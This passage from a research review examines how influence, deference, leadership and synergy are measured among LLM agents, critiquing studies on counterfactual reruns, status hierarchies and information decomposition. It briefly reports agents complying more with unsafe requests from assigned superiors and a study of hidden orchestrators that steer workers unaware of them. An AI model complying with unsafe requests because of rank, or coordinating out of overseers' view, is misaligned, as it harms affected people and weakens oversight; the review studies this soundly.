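Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, ran this test on 1,000 science and mathematics problems for each of two models, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Five agents each wrote a solution, and another agent, the integrator, read all five and gave the final answer. The researchers saved the solutions and reran only the integrator. The value of message i is

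τ<sub>i</sub> = P(correct with all five messages) − P(correct without message i)

On one problem about rolling metal, the Gemma integrator received five messages, all with wrong answers. It answered correctly in 13 of 40 runs with all five messages. Without one message, which contained a formula that leads to the correct answer, it was right in none of 20 runs, which gives the message a value of 32.5 percentage points. Without a different, harmful message, it was right in 19 of 20 runs, for a value of −62.5 points. An exposure graph would give the two messages identical arrows.

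Measuring the effect of a single message is much harder with people than with agents. Researchers can't make a person forget an argument and then try a different one, so they have to compare different people, which gives an average effect. An agent's state is mostly text. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, point out that if the log contains everything that later agents read, researchers can return to any moment and continue from there with a different message. The log must include tool results, stored memories and decisions about who acts next. Restoring the text does not undo changes an agent has made elsewhere, such as in a live database.

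### Sampling noise

Since replies to the same prompt vary, a single rerun is weak evidence of influence. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about a single model's reasoning and recommends sampling many continuations. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, pairs of runs with identical input differed in correctness 2.1% of the time for Gemma and 7.3% for gpt-oss.

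Sampling noise is worst when an agent is undecided. If it chooses an answer with probability one half whether or not it has read a message, how often it chooses that answer in 20 runs with the message and 20 without will still differ by at least 30 percentage points about 8% of the time.

Testing many messages and keeping those with the largest effects makes this worse, because the selection favours lucky results. Yang and colleagues took 73 messages with wrong answers that had seemed to help Gemma and tested each in 20 new runs. Only 34 passed, and the effects averaged about a third of their original size. Their most cautious estimate is that chance would produce up to about 21 passes. So some wrong solutions do help, but much less than the first round of reruns suggested.

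Researchers who can read a model's probabilities don't need to sample its next answer. In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities an agent gave each answer when a message was intact with those it gave when the message was missing or its words were shuffled. For Qwen3 4B, 5.7% of messages corrected the agent's answer and 1.2% introduced an error. The other 93% didn't change whether the agent was right, although some shifted its probabilities. A test based only on the chosen answer misses such shifts. For example, a message that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway has no influence under the definition in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026).

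### What to put in the message's place

Removing a message also shortens the prompt, so Yang and colleagues controlled for length by replacing the message with neutral text of the same word count. The helpful wrong solutions raised accuracy by 25.5 points compared with removal and by 20.0 points compared with neutral text, so most of the benefit came from their content.

Another objection to removing a message, from Chen and colleagues, is that it gives later agents an unusual prompt, since an agent would hardly ever send an empty message. More reruns do not correct for this. Chen and colleagues instead replace the message with others that the same agent might have written at that point. This measures the effect of what the agent said rather than the effect of its speaking at all. An agent that always gives the same advice would therefore have no influence by this measure, even if the group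 would fail without that advice.

The choice of intervention can change which agents look important. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compares interventions on whole agents. Removing the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, lowered success by 0.16 to 0.34. Running it on a different model changed success by at most 0.04 in either direction, so the groups depended much more on having an orchestrator than on which model it used.

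Removing agents one at a time can also hide influence. If B and C both send D the same correct proof, removing either one still leaves D with the proof, so neither seems to matter. *Agents that Matter* uses Shapley values, which average an agent's effect over different combinations of interventions on the others. This would give B and C equal credit, but the number of combinations doubles with each added agent.

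### Indirect influence

Agent A's message can change agent B's behaviour by changing what agent C says to B. Suppose A tells C that the café is closed, C proposes the library, and B picks the library with probability 0.9. In one rerun, researchers remove A's message but keep C's proposal, and B picks the library with probability 0.85. In another, they remove A's message and let C write a new proposal. C usually suggests the café, and B picks the library with probability 0.3. The direct effect of A's message on B is 0.05 (0.9 − 0.85), and its total effect is 0.6 (0.9 − 0.3).

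*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) warns about this case, where an early step has almost no direct effect but a large total one. Lorè and colleagues measured direct effects by replaying single decisions with the past fixed. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a measure between direct and total effects. It replaces one of an assistant's earlier replies with a placeholder and regenerates the later replies, but keeps the user's messages as recorded. The result includes how the assistant reacts to its own changed history, but not how the user would react to it.

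Total effects are harder to estimate in long chains of agents. Chen and colleagues sampled four versions of the opening message in several workflows built on Qwen3 4B and continued each version four times. They then ranked the versions twice, using a different half of the continuations each time. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The correlation fell mainly because the choice of opening message made much less difference to the outcome in the longest chains, although the noise also roughly doubled between the shortest and longest.

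### Reruns of a debate

Batra and colleagues applied these ideas to debates among three copies of a model. Control agents reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers.

The researchers then rebuilt the messages that disagreeing peers had sent. Showing Qwen3.5 9B only the peers' final answers multiplied the odds that it would choose a peer's answer over its own by about 1.8, while showing only their reasoning multiplied those odds by about 3.7. All three models also gave the same text more weight when it was labeled as their own earlier response.

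In one experiment, Qwen agents had to answer immediately after reading what their peers wrote, before writing any reasoning. Of the agents that later changed their answer, 65% already gave the new one at this point, compared with 22% in the control condition. An agent may therefore change its answer before it writes its explanation for the change, which makes the explanation weak evidence about who persuaded it.

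Influence also made the agents' errors less independent. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness, three agents are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. With ρ = 0.95, that is 3 / 2.9, or about 1.03. After twelve rounds on questions where they had first disagreed, the debating groups were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters and the control groups 1.70 to 2.10. The comparison isolates the effect of communication, though only for three models of modest size.

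### Comparison of the measures

| Measure | Data needed | Direction | Causal standing | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure graph | Log of who received which messages | Sender to reader | Shows only that influence was possible | Includes messages the reader ignored |
| Realised-influence graph (Liu and colleagues) | Exposure graph and an assumed attention width | Source to reader | Depends on the formula | Weights may not match what agents use |
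| Mutual information | Paired records of behaviour | None | Association | Shared prompts and training look like contact |
| Semantic transfer entropy (Goodall and colleagues) | Ordered transcript and a scoring model | Source to target | Prediction; causal only without hidden common causes | Counts shared plans as transfer |
| Partnerward pull (Ko and Geiping) | Endpoints from self-play and mixed-play | Each partner separately | Effect of changing partners, if noise is small | Random variation looks like pull |
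| Share of disagreements won (Xu and colleagues) | Answers given alone and the group's final answer | Between two sides | Shows whose answer prevailed, not why | Mixes persuasion with majority pressure |
| Rerun with later messages fixed | Saved prompt and repeated calls | Message to reader | Direct effect | Misses influence through other agents |
| Rerun with later messages regenerated | Complete saved state and many full runs | Message to outcome | Total effect | Small effects disappear in noise |

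## Status, leadership and hierarchy among agents

In a hierarchy, some agents regularly defer to others, and the ranking lasts. A ranking can have several origins:

- Assigned rank: a prompt makes one agent the manager and another the trainee.
- Rank that follows ability: agents defer most to whichever of them gives the best answers.
- Rank that arises from interaction: agents with the same model and equivalent prompts start as equals, and one comes to lead because of what happened earlier in the run.

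If agent B keeps following agent A, the transcript alone may not show why. Most experiments on status among agents assign the ranks, so they can show how agents respond to a hierarchy but not whether they would form one themselves.

### Expectation states theory

Expectation states theory is a sociological account of how rankings form in small groups working on a shared task. Members form expectations about how useful each person's contributions will be, often from cues unrelated to the task, such as occupation or gender. They give the people they expect most from more chances to speak, judge their suggestions more favourably and defer to them more often, which seems to confirm the expectations. In 1972, the sociologists Joseph Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch tested the theory on pairs of enlisted Air Force personnel, who judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white.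 The researchers told each participant that their partner had a different rank. Participants who believed their partner outranked them changed their answers more often, although military rank has no bearing on the task.

### Barkett's film-review experiment

Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, adapted this design for agents. Two agents read the same film review and separately rated how positive it was, from 0 to 1. Each then read a description of its partner, saw both ratings and could revise its own. The final prompt told both agents that taking the partner's judgement into account was legitimate and valuable. An agent counted as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 towards its partner's.

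The first agent in each pair ran on GPT-4.1 nano, and the second ran on either the same model or the older, weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each row of the table covers about 500 trials.

| Second agent's model | Status descriptions | First agent (GPT-4.1 nano) deferred | Second agent deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
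| GPT-3.5 Turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

With equal models, the descriptions produced a 35-percentage-point gap between the junior and senior agents. With unequal models, descriptions that matched ability halved the stronger model's deference but didn't change the weaker model's. When the descriptions were reversed, both agents deferred about three quarters of the time.

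Barkett concludes that differences in ability outweigh status, and suggests that the models can implicitly sense which of them is more capable. But the stronger and weaker models deferred at almost the same rate when the descriptions were equal or absent, so the table doesn't support a ranking by ability. It is also unclear how an agent could have inferred its partner's ability from a single number. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 Turbo defers about three quarters of the time, however it and its partner are described.

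GPT-4.1 nano's deference rose from 42.5% to 75.7% when its equal-status partner ran on the other model. Part of this rise may come from how the experiment counts deference. An agent can move towards its partner only if their first ratings differ, and two copies of one model probably gave identical ratings more often than two different models did. Reporting deference only for trials where the first ratings differed would show how much this matters.

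The wording of the agents' descriptions also mattered. In a pilot, Barkett gave the agents credentials such as degrees and years of experience, and the gap in deference was only 6 points and not statistically significant. The main experiment called one agent the senior expert and team leader and stated whose judgement took precedence. GPT-4.1 nano was therefore partly following an instruction about whom to believe, whereas Berger's participants deferred to a rank that was irrelevant to the task.

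The experiment could not have detected a ranking that arose by itself. Each pair rated one review and never met again, so no habit of leading or following could develop. Averaging across pairs would also have hidden a ranking, because if the first agent came to lead in half the pairs and the second agent in the other half, both would have the same average deference.

### Power, language and persuasion

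Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, also assigned ranks, but through occupations. They used six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, and 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef.

In human groups, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than other members. Four of the models reproduced this pattern, most strongly GPT-4.1. Its low-status agents used first-person singular pronouns for 2.32% of their words and plural ones for 2.94%, compared with 1.66% and 3.66% for its high-status agents. Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3 Medium showed no difference. People of lower status also tend to adapt their style to their partner's, for instance in how often they use articles and prepositions. Agents running on the Llama, Qwen and Phi models adapted too, but high-status agents did so about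 as much as low-status ones.

Tests of persuasion are more informative about deference than pronouns, which may show only that a model has learned how principals talk. In these tests, one agent tried to change another's mind, and GPT-5 judged whether it had succeeded. High-status persuaders succeeded more often with every model, by 1.6 percentage points (Llama 3.1 70B) to 6.4 (Phi-3 Medium). Agents also complied slightly more often with unsafe requests from a superior than from a subordinate (9.8% versus 6.1% for GPT-4.1).

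Most of these differences were present by the fifth turn and shrank slightly by the fifteenth. For Qwen, the advantage of high-status persuaders fell from 5.9 to 5.1 points. This pattern fits agents that read their roles at the start and are guided by them a little less as the conversation gets longer. If the agents were building a ranking through their conversation, the differences should have grown.

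### Guards and prisoners

*I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024) based its setting on the 1971 Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. One agent played a guard and the other a prisoner who wanted either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The guard sent ten messages and the prisoner nine. The researchers varied both agents' personalities and ran 2,000 conversations with five open models. They dropped Mixtral and Mistral, whose agents broke the rules of the role-play in 73% and 91% of conversations, for example by switching roles.

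Among the remaining models, Llama 3 prisoners obtained yard time in 65% of conversations and escape in 3%. They usually didn't ask to escape. Among prisoners who pursued their goal, the odds of success were about three times as high when the guard was respectful and the prisoner peaceful as when their personalities were unspecified. An abusive guard reduced the odds by more than three quarters.

Toxic language also depended mainly on the guard's prompt. Giving the guard an abusive personality, rather than leaving it unspecified, raised the share of toxic messages in a conversation by about 25 percentage points, and a respectful personality lowered it by about 12. Some toxic language appeared even when neither agent's prompt described a personality.

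Campedelli and colleagues then tested whether each agent's toxicity helped predict how toxic the other's next message would be. In every scenario, at least three quarters of conversations showed no significant effect. With so few messages per agent, the tests could detect only strong effects, but they showed no sign that the agents provoked each other. The assigned roles and personalities explain most of what happened.

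### Elected leaders

Agents can also choose who fills a position created by the researchers. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had groups of eight or twenty agents harvest a shared resource that regrew after each of up to six cycles. If the group took too much, the resource ran out and the simulation ended. Four agents were candidates, with personas that ranged from altruistic to competitive. Before each harvest, the candidates proposed policies and the other agents voted. The winner's policy guided the group, and the winner reported on the harvest and opened the discussion. Other groups had a fixed leader or no leader.

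The experiment used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across 640 simulations, groups with elections harvested 55.4% more in total than leaderless groups and 16.7% more than groups with fixed leaders. The table shows the results for eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful.

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118.1 | 1.9 |
| Elected | 178.6 | 4.5 |
| Fixed, average of four personas | 167.2 | 3.8 |
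| Fixed, prosocial persona | 220.6 | 5.8 |
| Fixed, competitive persona | 101.2 | 1.1 |

Groups with a fixed prosocial leader, whose persona values the group's reward, did better than groups that elected their leaders. Elections therefore helped these groups by keeping out bad leaders, since competitive candidates often received no votes. The comparison with leaderless groups is harder to interpret because those groups contained only neutral personas, while half the members of an eight-agent group with elections were candidates, some with personas that made them harvest very little. Some of the gain over leaderless groups may come from these candidates' own restraint.

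To measure influence, Faulkner and colleagues counted how often other agents mentioned each candidate or nominated it to speak next. In groups with one candidate of each type, prosocial candidates scored 82.6 and competitive ones 63.4, not a significant difference. They conclude that influence was widely spread despite clear electoral preferences. However, an agent might mention a competitive candidate to complain that it has taken too much, so a mention doesn't necessarily indicate deference.

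### Hidden orchestrators

In many commercial systems, an orchestrator directs other agents that do not know it exists. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared three arrangements of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents in 365 runs, with one agent acting as an openly named leader, a hidden orchestrator or an equal member. The leader sent summaries under its own name, while the orchestrator's edited messages reached the others as automatic updates to team policy. Agents could speak publicly, whisper to one another or write private monologues.

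In the first task, the groups discussed a series of coercive demands from an automated building manager. Fukui scored each group on a "dissociation index", which rises with the share of private monologue and with protective vocabulary and falls with sexual vocabulary. Despite its name, the index only counts words and types of action and does not directly measure a psychological state. Among groups whose prompts included detailed ethical principles, the index was about one standard deviation higher with a hidden orchestrator than with a visible leader.

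The hidden orchestrators used monologue for 44% of their actions, compared with 22% for visible leaders and 11% for the orchestrators' own workers. Visible leaders spoke about 195 more words than their workers, while hidden orchestrators spoke about 162 fewer than theirs. An agent that reads in its prompt that the others don't know it exists has an obvious reason to speak less in public, so the orchestrators may simply have been following their role.

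Workers used monologue for 11% of their actions, compared with 6% in groups without a leader, even though the prompts in both cases described them as equal team members. But the workers also received policy updates, which the leaderless groups did not, and these could explain the difference. Sending the same updates from a fixed script, with no orchestrator, would show whether the hidden orchestrator itself had any effect.

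In the second task, the groups reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. All 125 groups were scored as finding at least one, and Fukui concludes that tests of output can miss changes in how agents behave internally. But the scoring looked for keywords, and it also registered hits in all 60 reviews of a specification with no planted errors. The result is therefore weak evidence that the arrangement had no effect on the work.

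Fukui registered the hypotheses after collecting all the data for the first task but before analysing any data. The registered tests included the comparison of dissociation between arrangements, while the comparisons between orchestrators and workers were exploratory.

### Measuring a ranking

When nobody has assigned the ranks, researchers need a way to decide whether there is a ranking at all. One measure, which H. G. Landau introduced in 1951 for animal societies, starts by comparing every pair of agents. An agent wins a pair if the other defers to it more often than the reverse. If there are n agents and agent i wins V<sub>i</sub> pairs, Landau's h is

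h = 12 / (n³ − n) × Σ<sub>i</sub> (V<sub>i</sub> − (n − 1)/2)²

Here (n − 1)/2 is the average number of wins. With four agents, this average is 1.5. If the agents have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, the squared deviations are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which add up to 5. The factor in front is 12/60, so h = 1, which means a perfect ranking. If three agents form a cycle, in which B defers to A, C to B and A to C, each has one win, which equals the average, so h = 0.

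Small groups often look hierarchical by chance. If a coin toss decided which agent dominated in each pair, the average value of h would be 3/(n + 1), which is 0.6 for four agents and 0.14 for twenty. More than a third of four-agent groups (24 of the 64 possible sets of results) would have a perfect ranking. Researchers therefore need to compare h with its value in shuffled data, and to calculate it separately for the early and late parts of a run because the ranking may change during the run.

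A high h doesn't show how the ranking arose, but repeating the run helps to find out. If the same agent ranks first every time, the cause is probably something it started with, such as a stronger model, a more forceful persona or the first turn to speak. If different agents lead in different runs, and each keeps its lead until its run ends, the ranking probably arose from the interaction. The same logic applies to the naming game, where populations of identical agents could settle on different names.

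### Leaders that nobody appointed

The largest body of evidence on unassigned leadership comes from an experiment in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Teams of Qwen3.8-27B agents had up to 12 hours for tasks such as writing fast code or locating a source of groundwater pollution. The agents shared a forum where posting and reading were optional, and no agent had a role or a manager.

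The researchers searched the posts from 707 runs for instructions addressed to a named teammate, and found eight or more in 149 runs. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only five of these runs, all with small teams working on the pollution task. The agent that gave the most instructions in a run typically wrote about a third of them. Agents didn't simply follow whoever had the best score either, since that agent received 17.5% of all agreements with teammates and the same share of all rejections.

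Wang and colleagues examined one of the five exceptions in detail. In a team of five, agent 4 found a promising set of values for the pollution source. Eight minutes later, agent 2 thanked it, divided the remaining search among the team and began to set rules for everyone. Over the next five hours, agent 2 wrote 31 of the team's 56 instructions to named teammates. It decided which directions to abandon and organised a relay in which each agent tested the next step.

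Instructions show only that an agent tried to lead, so the logs of what the agents did next are better evidence of leadership. Agent 3 opened a post that assigned it a step, announced the step within a minute and submitted it about two and a half minutes later. When agent 2 told agent 4 to hold back, agent 4 agreed, and its submissions fell from 9.1 to 4.0 per 20 minutes before recovering. The agents ran on the same model and had no assigned roles, so this is a credible case of rank arising from interaction, but it is only one run. Restarting the run many times from just before agent 2's first instructions would show whether agent 2 usually took charge and whether the team would have divided the work the same way without its leadership.

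The leader brought no clear benefit, as the team finished fourth of the ten five-agent teams on that task. On three tasks, ten-agent teams with an appointed manager who assigned the work scored lower than teams without one. But workers in the managed teams could communicate only through the manager, and this restriction may have done more harm than the manager's rank itself.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) also reports nearly flat groups. As the number of self-organising agents rose from 4 to 64, the average depth of their hierarchy grew only from one level to two. The agents also kept inventing new roles for each task instead of keeping fixed ones, which makes a lasting ranking less likely. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes an incident outside experiments in which an unappointed agent came to direct hundreds of others, but notes that the evidence does not establish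 a stable rank.

The forum post *Emergent Leadership and Frame Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems (Claude Opus 4.6)* makes much stronger claims. It reports that leadership dynamics developed in over 1,000 simulated social games, and that leadership collapsed in 95% of cases after a leader contradicted itself but in only 10% after a factual error. It also proposes a set of "AI Leadership Equations". The post doesn't explain how the games worked, what counted as a leader or a collapse, or how often leadership changed when nothing had gone wrong. Some agent will always be the most influential in a game, even if influence is random. Without these details, even a large number of games adds little to the case for spontaneous hierarchy.

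### Attention on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, where they post, comment and vote in communities called submolts. Several analyses from early 2026 measured how unequally activity and attention were distributed there. A common measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything.

| Analysis | Measure | Result |
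|---|---|---|
| *Let There Be Claws* (2026) | Gini coefficient for upvotes | 0.992 |
| *Let There Be Claws* | Gini coefficient for posts | 0.601 |
| *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) | Gini coefficient for activity | 0.839 |
| *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) | Incoming interactions received by the top 10% of agents | Nearly half |
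| *MoltGraph* (2026) | Engagement accounted for by the top 1% of agents | 29% |

Attention was concentrated, and upvotes much more so than posts, but this can happen without any agent deferring to another. If a site shows popular posts first, an early lead in votes brings more readers and more votes, even when the posts are equally good. *Let There Be Claws* found that accounts that joined early got a disproportionate share of attention, which fits this explanation, although they also had more time to collect votes. Only about 1% of the links between commenters and the authors they replied to ran in both directions, so there was little sustained exchange in which one agent could learn to follow another.

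*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked more directly for lasting authority and found none. A small group of agents wrote a large share of the comments, but even the accounts that received the most comments got only a small fraction of the total.

People also influenced these patterns. An agent's owner sets it up and can tell it what to post, and vote and comment counts don't distinguish the owner's words from the agent's. These figures therefore cannot show how much of the inequality the agents produced themselves. To find out, researchers would need the owners' instructions as well as the public posts, or a copy of the platform on which no one could intervene after the start.

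## Information that only the group carries

A group of agents can carry information that no single agent carries, which is called synergy. Measures that examine one agent at a time, such as semantic transfer entropy, can't detect it. For example, suppose a corridor light has a switch at each end and is on when the switches are in different positions, a rule that logicians call exclusive or. If a separate coin toss decides each switch's position, seeing one switch gives 0 bits of information about the light, because the other switch is equally likely to match it or differ from it. Seeing both gives 1 bit, which is enough to tell whether the light is on.

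If the two switches always had the same position and the light copied them, either switch would give the full bit and the other would add nothing. The information would then be entirely redundant.

### Partial information decomposition

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided the information that two sources X₁ and X₂ give about a target Y into four parts. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to each source, R is the redundancy and S is the synergy:

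I(X₁,X₂;Y) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

I(X₁;Y) = U₁ + R

I(X₂;Y) = U₂ + R

With the two independent switches, the first line is 1 and the last two are 0, so S = 1. With the identical switches, all three lines are 1, so R = 1 and the other parts are 0.

The three equations usually do not determine the four unknowns, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy. For each possible value of the target, Williams and Beer take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about it, then average these minimums. A simpler rule sets R to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y).

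Both rules can find redundancy between sources that have nothing in common. Riedl and Rosas (2026) point this out for the simpler rule in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. Suppose the target is a record of two independent coin tosses, and each source is the result of one toss. Together the sources give 2 bits about the target, and each alone gives 1. Both rules set R = 1, which leaves no unique information and S = 1, even though each source gives only the result of its own toss. One of Riedl's tests, discussed below, uses a target of this kind.

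A full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources because the number of parts grows so fast as sources are added. Studies of groups this large have to examine pairs and triplets, or use a summary score.

### The guessing game

*Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011) introduced a game for people that Riedl gives to ten GPT-4.1 agents. The agents try to make their guesses add up to a hidden total, guided by announcements of "too high" or "too low". Each guess is a whole number from 0 to 50, and the agents do not know how many others are playing.

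Agents that all use the same strategy can get stuck. Suppose ten agents each guess a whole number, and their guesses must add up to 55. If every agent repeatedly halves the remaining range, they guess 25, 12, 6, 3, 4 and 5, for totals of 250, 120, 60, 30, 40 and 50. Since 5 is too low, 6 is too high and no whole number lies between them, the group then swings between 50 and 60. Ten equal guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the agents can reach 55 only by guessing differently from one another, for instance with five guesses of 5 and five of 6.

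Random variation can create such differences. In 7,150 preliminary games with 3 to 15 agents, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%, and each additional agent lowered them by about 8%.

The main experiment had 200 groups for each of three prompts. All three included instructions to begin by halving the range and to follow the feedback. The plain prompt contained only these instructions. The persona prompt also gave each agent one of 20 characters, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt, named after the ability to reason about what others think, kept the personas and added instructions to consider what the others might guess. It suggested that others might have roles such as guessing higher or lower, and instructed each agent to adapt its own adjustment "to complement the group". Agents that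 take on different roles under this prompt are therefore partly following instructions.

### Measuring the pairs and the whole

Riedl's tests use time-delayed mutual information, the mutual information between a variable now and a variable later. From one round to the next, it is 1 bit for an agent that alternates between high and low, and zero for an agent that tosses a coin every round. An agent's state X is its guess minus an equal share of the target, so with ten agents and a target of 55, a guess of 6 becomes +0.5. The macro signal V is the group's total minus the target. Riedl reduces each series to two values, high and low, to get usable estimates from short games.

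The pairwise synergy test uses two agents' present states as the sources and the pair of their next states as the target. The program computes the synergy using Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy. A group's score is the median synergy over its 45 pairs.

The macro criterion asks whether the group's error predicts the next error better than the agents do separately:

I(V<sub>t</sub>;V<sub>t+1</sub>) − Σ<sub>k</sub> I(X<sub>k,t</sub>;V<sub>t+1</sub>)

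A positive score points to synergy, but a negative score does not rule it out. Suppose one coin toss gives three agents the same state, they keep it throughout the game, and V equals that state. V carries 1 bit of information about its own next value, and so does each agent, so the score is 1 − 3 = −2. Now add two agents that flip the corridor switches at random every round but always leave the light as it started, which was on or off with equal probability. Let V record both the shared state and the light. V now carries 2 bits about its next value, and each new agent alone carries none, so the score is 2 − 3 = −1. The score is negative even though the group has 1 bit of synergy, because the formula subtracts the bit shared by the first three agents three times.

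A positive score can also arise when agents pay no attention to one another. Suppose three agents each toss a coin to choose high or low, and the majority determines whether the announcement is "too high" or "too low". All three then choose low after "too high" and high after "too low", so the next error is the opposite of the present one. The present error therefore gives 1 bit of information about the next. One agent's choice matches the majority three times in four, so it gives only 0.19 bits, and the score is 1 − 3 × 0.19 = 0.43. The agents are coupled, because every guess affects an announcement that they all receive, but they need no roles and no reasoning about one another.

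The triplet measures ask how well three agents together predict the group's next error, and how much they add to the best pair among them:

I₃ = I(X<sub>i,t</sub>, X<sub>j,t</sub>, X<sub>k,t</sub> ; V<sub>t+1</sub>)

G₃ = I₃ − the largest I₂ among the three pairs

where I₂ is the same quantity for two agents. Three identical agents that predict the error perfectly have I₃ = 1 and G₃ = 0. If the next error depends on whether an odd number of three coins landed heads, I₃ = 1 and G₃ = 1, because no pair reveals anything.

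Riedl's coalition test does not search for a subgroup. The group's score is the median over all 120 triplets, so one closely linked trio would hardly affect it. The pairwise and triplet tests can entirely miss synergy among four or more agents. According to *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026), synergy becomes far more prominent as the set of variables grows.

### What the shuffles remove

Riedl compares all these estimates with the two kinds of shuffled data described earlier. The row shuffle, which swaps guesses among the agents within each round, removes lasting roles but leaves the group's total unchanged.

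Riedl's main text describes the column shuffle as a shift in time between the agents' series, but the appendix describes cutting the game into blocks and reordering them while keeping all ten agents together. The blocks are two rounds long in the bias-corrected tests. This procedure preserves the alignment within a round but disrupts the order of events, including each agent's own habits.

As a result, data from agents that have no effect on one another can look more synergistic than the shuffled data. For example, two agents that each hold a number for several rounds before changing it, independently of each other, score close to 1 bit on the pairwise test, like the two coins. Reordering the blocks breaks up the long runs and lowers the score.

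A regular oscillation causes the opposite error. If every agent alternates between 5 and 6, every block contains a 5 followed by a 6, and reordering the blocks changes nothing. Riedl corrects each score by subtracting the median shuffled score, so the corrected scores here would be 0, even though the group's next move is perfectly predictable.

### Results with GPT-4.1

The p-values in the table test whether the corrected scores are typically above zero.

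| Measure | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Macro criterion | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| I₃ | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. G₃ was close to zero in both persona conditions and slightly positive with the plain prompt (p = 0.026).

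The theory-of-mind prompt had the fewest groups with significant pairwise synergy, which Riedl calls emergence capacity, and the weakest evidence on the macro criterion. Riedl's summary of the study nonetheless describes emergence capacity under this prompt as strong and sustained. The prompt stands out only on I₃, which counts redundant information as well as synergy. G₃ was near zero, meaning that the triplets predicted the group's error about as well as their best pairs did. Riedl accepts that pairwise alignment supports the stability of these groups, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the prompt turns an aggregate of agents into a "higher-order" collective.

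The near-zero I₃ with the other two prompts is also hard to interpret. Riedl takes it as a sign of chaotic, uncoordinated groups, but a group that swings regularly between 50 and 60 would produce the same corrected value.

The pairwise results depend heavily on what Riedl subtracts from the data first. One version removes each agent's linear trend over time, and another removes the guesses of a simulated agent that halves the range mechanically. When Riedl divides guesses into three levels instead of two, the versions give opposite results about which prompts produce synergy.

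| Subtracted first | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear trend | p = 0.0004 | p = 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | p = 0.991 |
| Simulated halving | p = 0.999 | p = 0.896 | p = 0.025 |

Riedl favours the second version because it removes what agents would do without coordinating, and attributes the theory-of-mind groups' failure in the first version to sparse data. That may be right, but the theory-of-mind result then depends on a fairly weak p-value from one of several analyses.

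The evidence for lasting differences between agents is firmer. Riedl fitted a model in which only the round affects the guesses, then tested whether giving each agent its own average, and then its own trend, improved the fit. Personas increased the number of groups with differentiated agents, and the theory-of-mind prompt increased it further. Some agents cited their character's experience, including one that compared the game to corralling cattle. The mix of personas in a group had no detectable effect on its success. Lasting differences between agents do not require interaction, though, since a cautious persona might guess low in any group or when playing alone.

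### Synergy, redundancy and success

Groups that fail play for longer, which gives patterns more time to form, so synergy measured over whole games could appear to cause failure. Riedl therefore used only the first ten rounds to examine how synergy relates to success. About 23% of groups played fewer than ten rounds, and Riedl reweighted the others to compensate.

The interaction between synergy and redundancy predicted success (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), though neither did on its own. Each extra unit of redundancy multiplies the odds ratio for a unit of synergy by about 1.27 (e<sup>0.24</sup>). Riedl concludes that groups do best when agents share a goal and contribute different things. Riedl also tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved success by raising synergy, but the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

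The two-coin example suggests an explanation other than teamwork. Under the simpler redundancy rule, which this analysis used, two agents that behave predictably but independently score high on both redundancy and synergy. Identical agents score high only on redundancy, and erratic agents score high on neither. The interaction between synergy and redundancy may therefore pick out groups whose agents hold steady at different numbers. That would help in this game, but it is not information that only the group carries. Synergy and redundancy also weren't randomly assigned, so other features of the groups could explain the association.

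### Combining 600 weak results

On the macro criterion, only 21 of the 600 groups (3.5%) were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 30 or so that chance alone would produce. Yet the combined test gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶.

The two results are compatible. Fisher's method combines k independent p-values into the sum

−2 Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>

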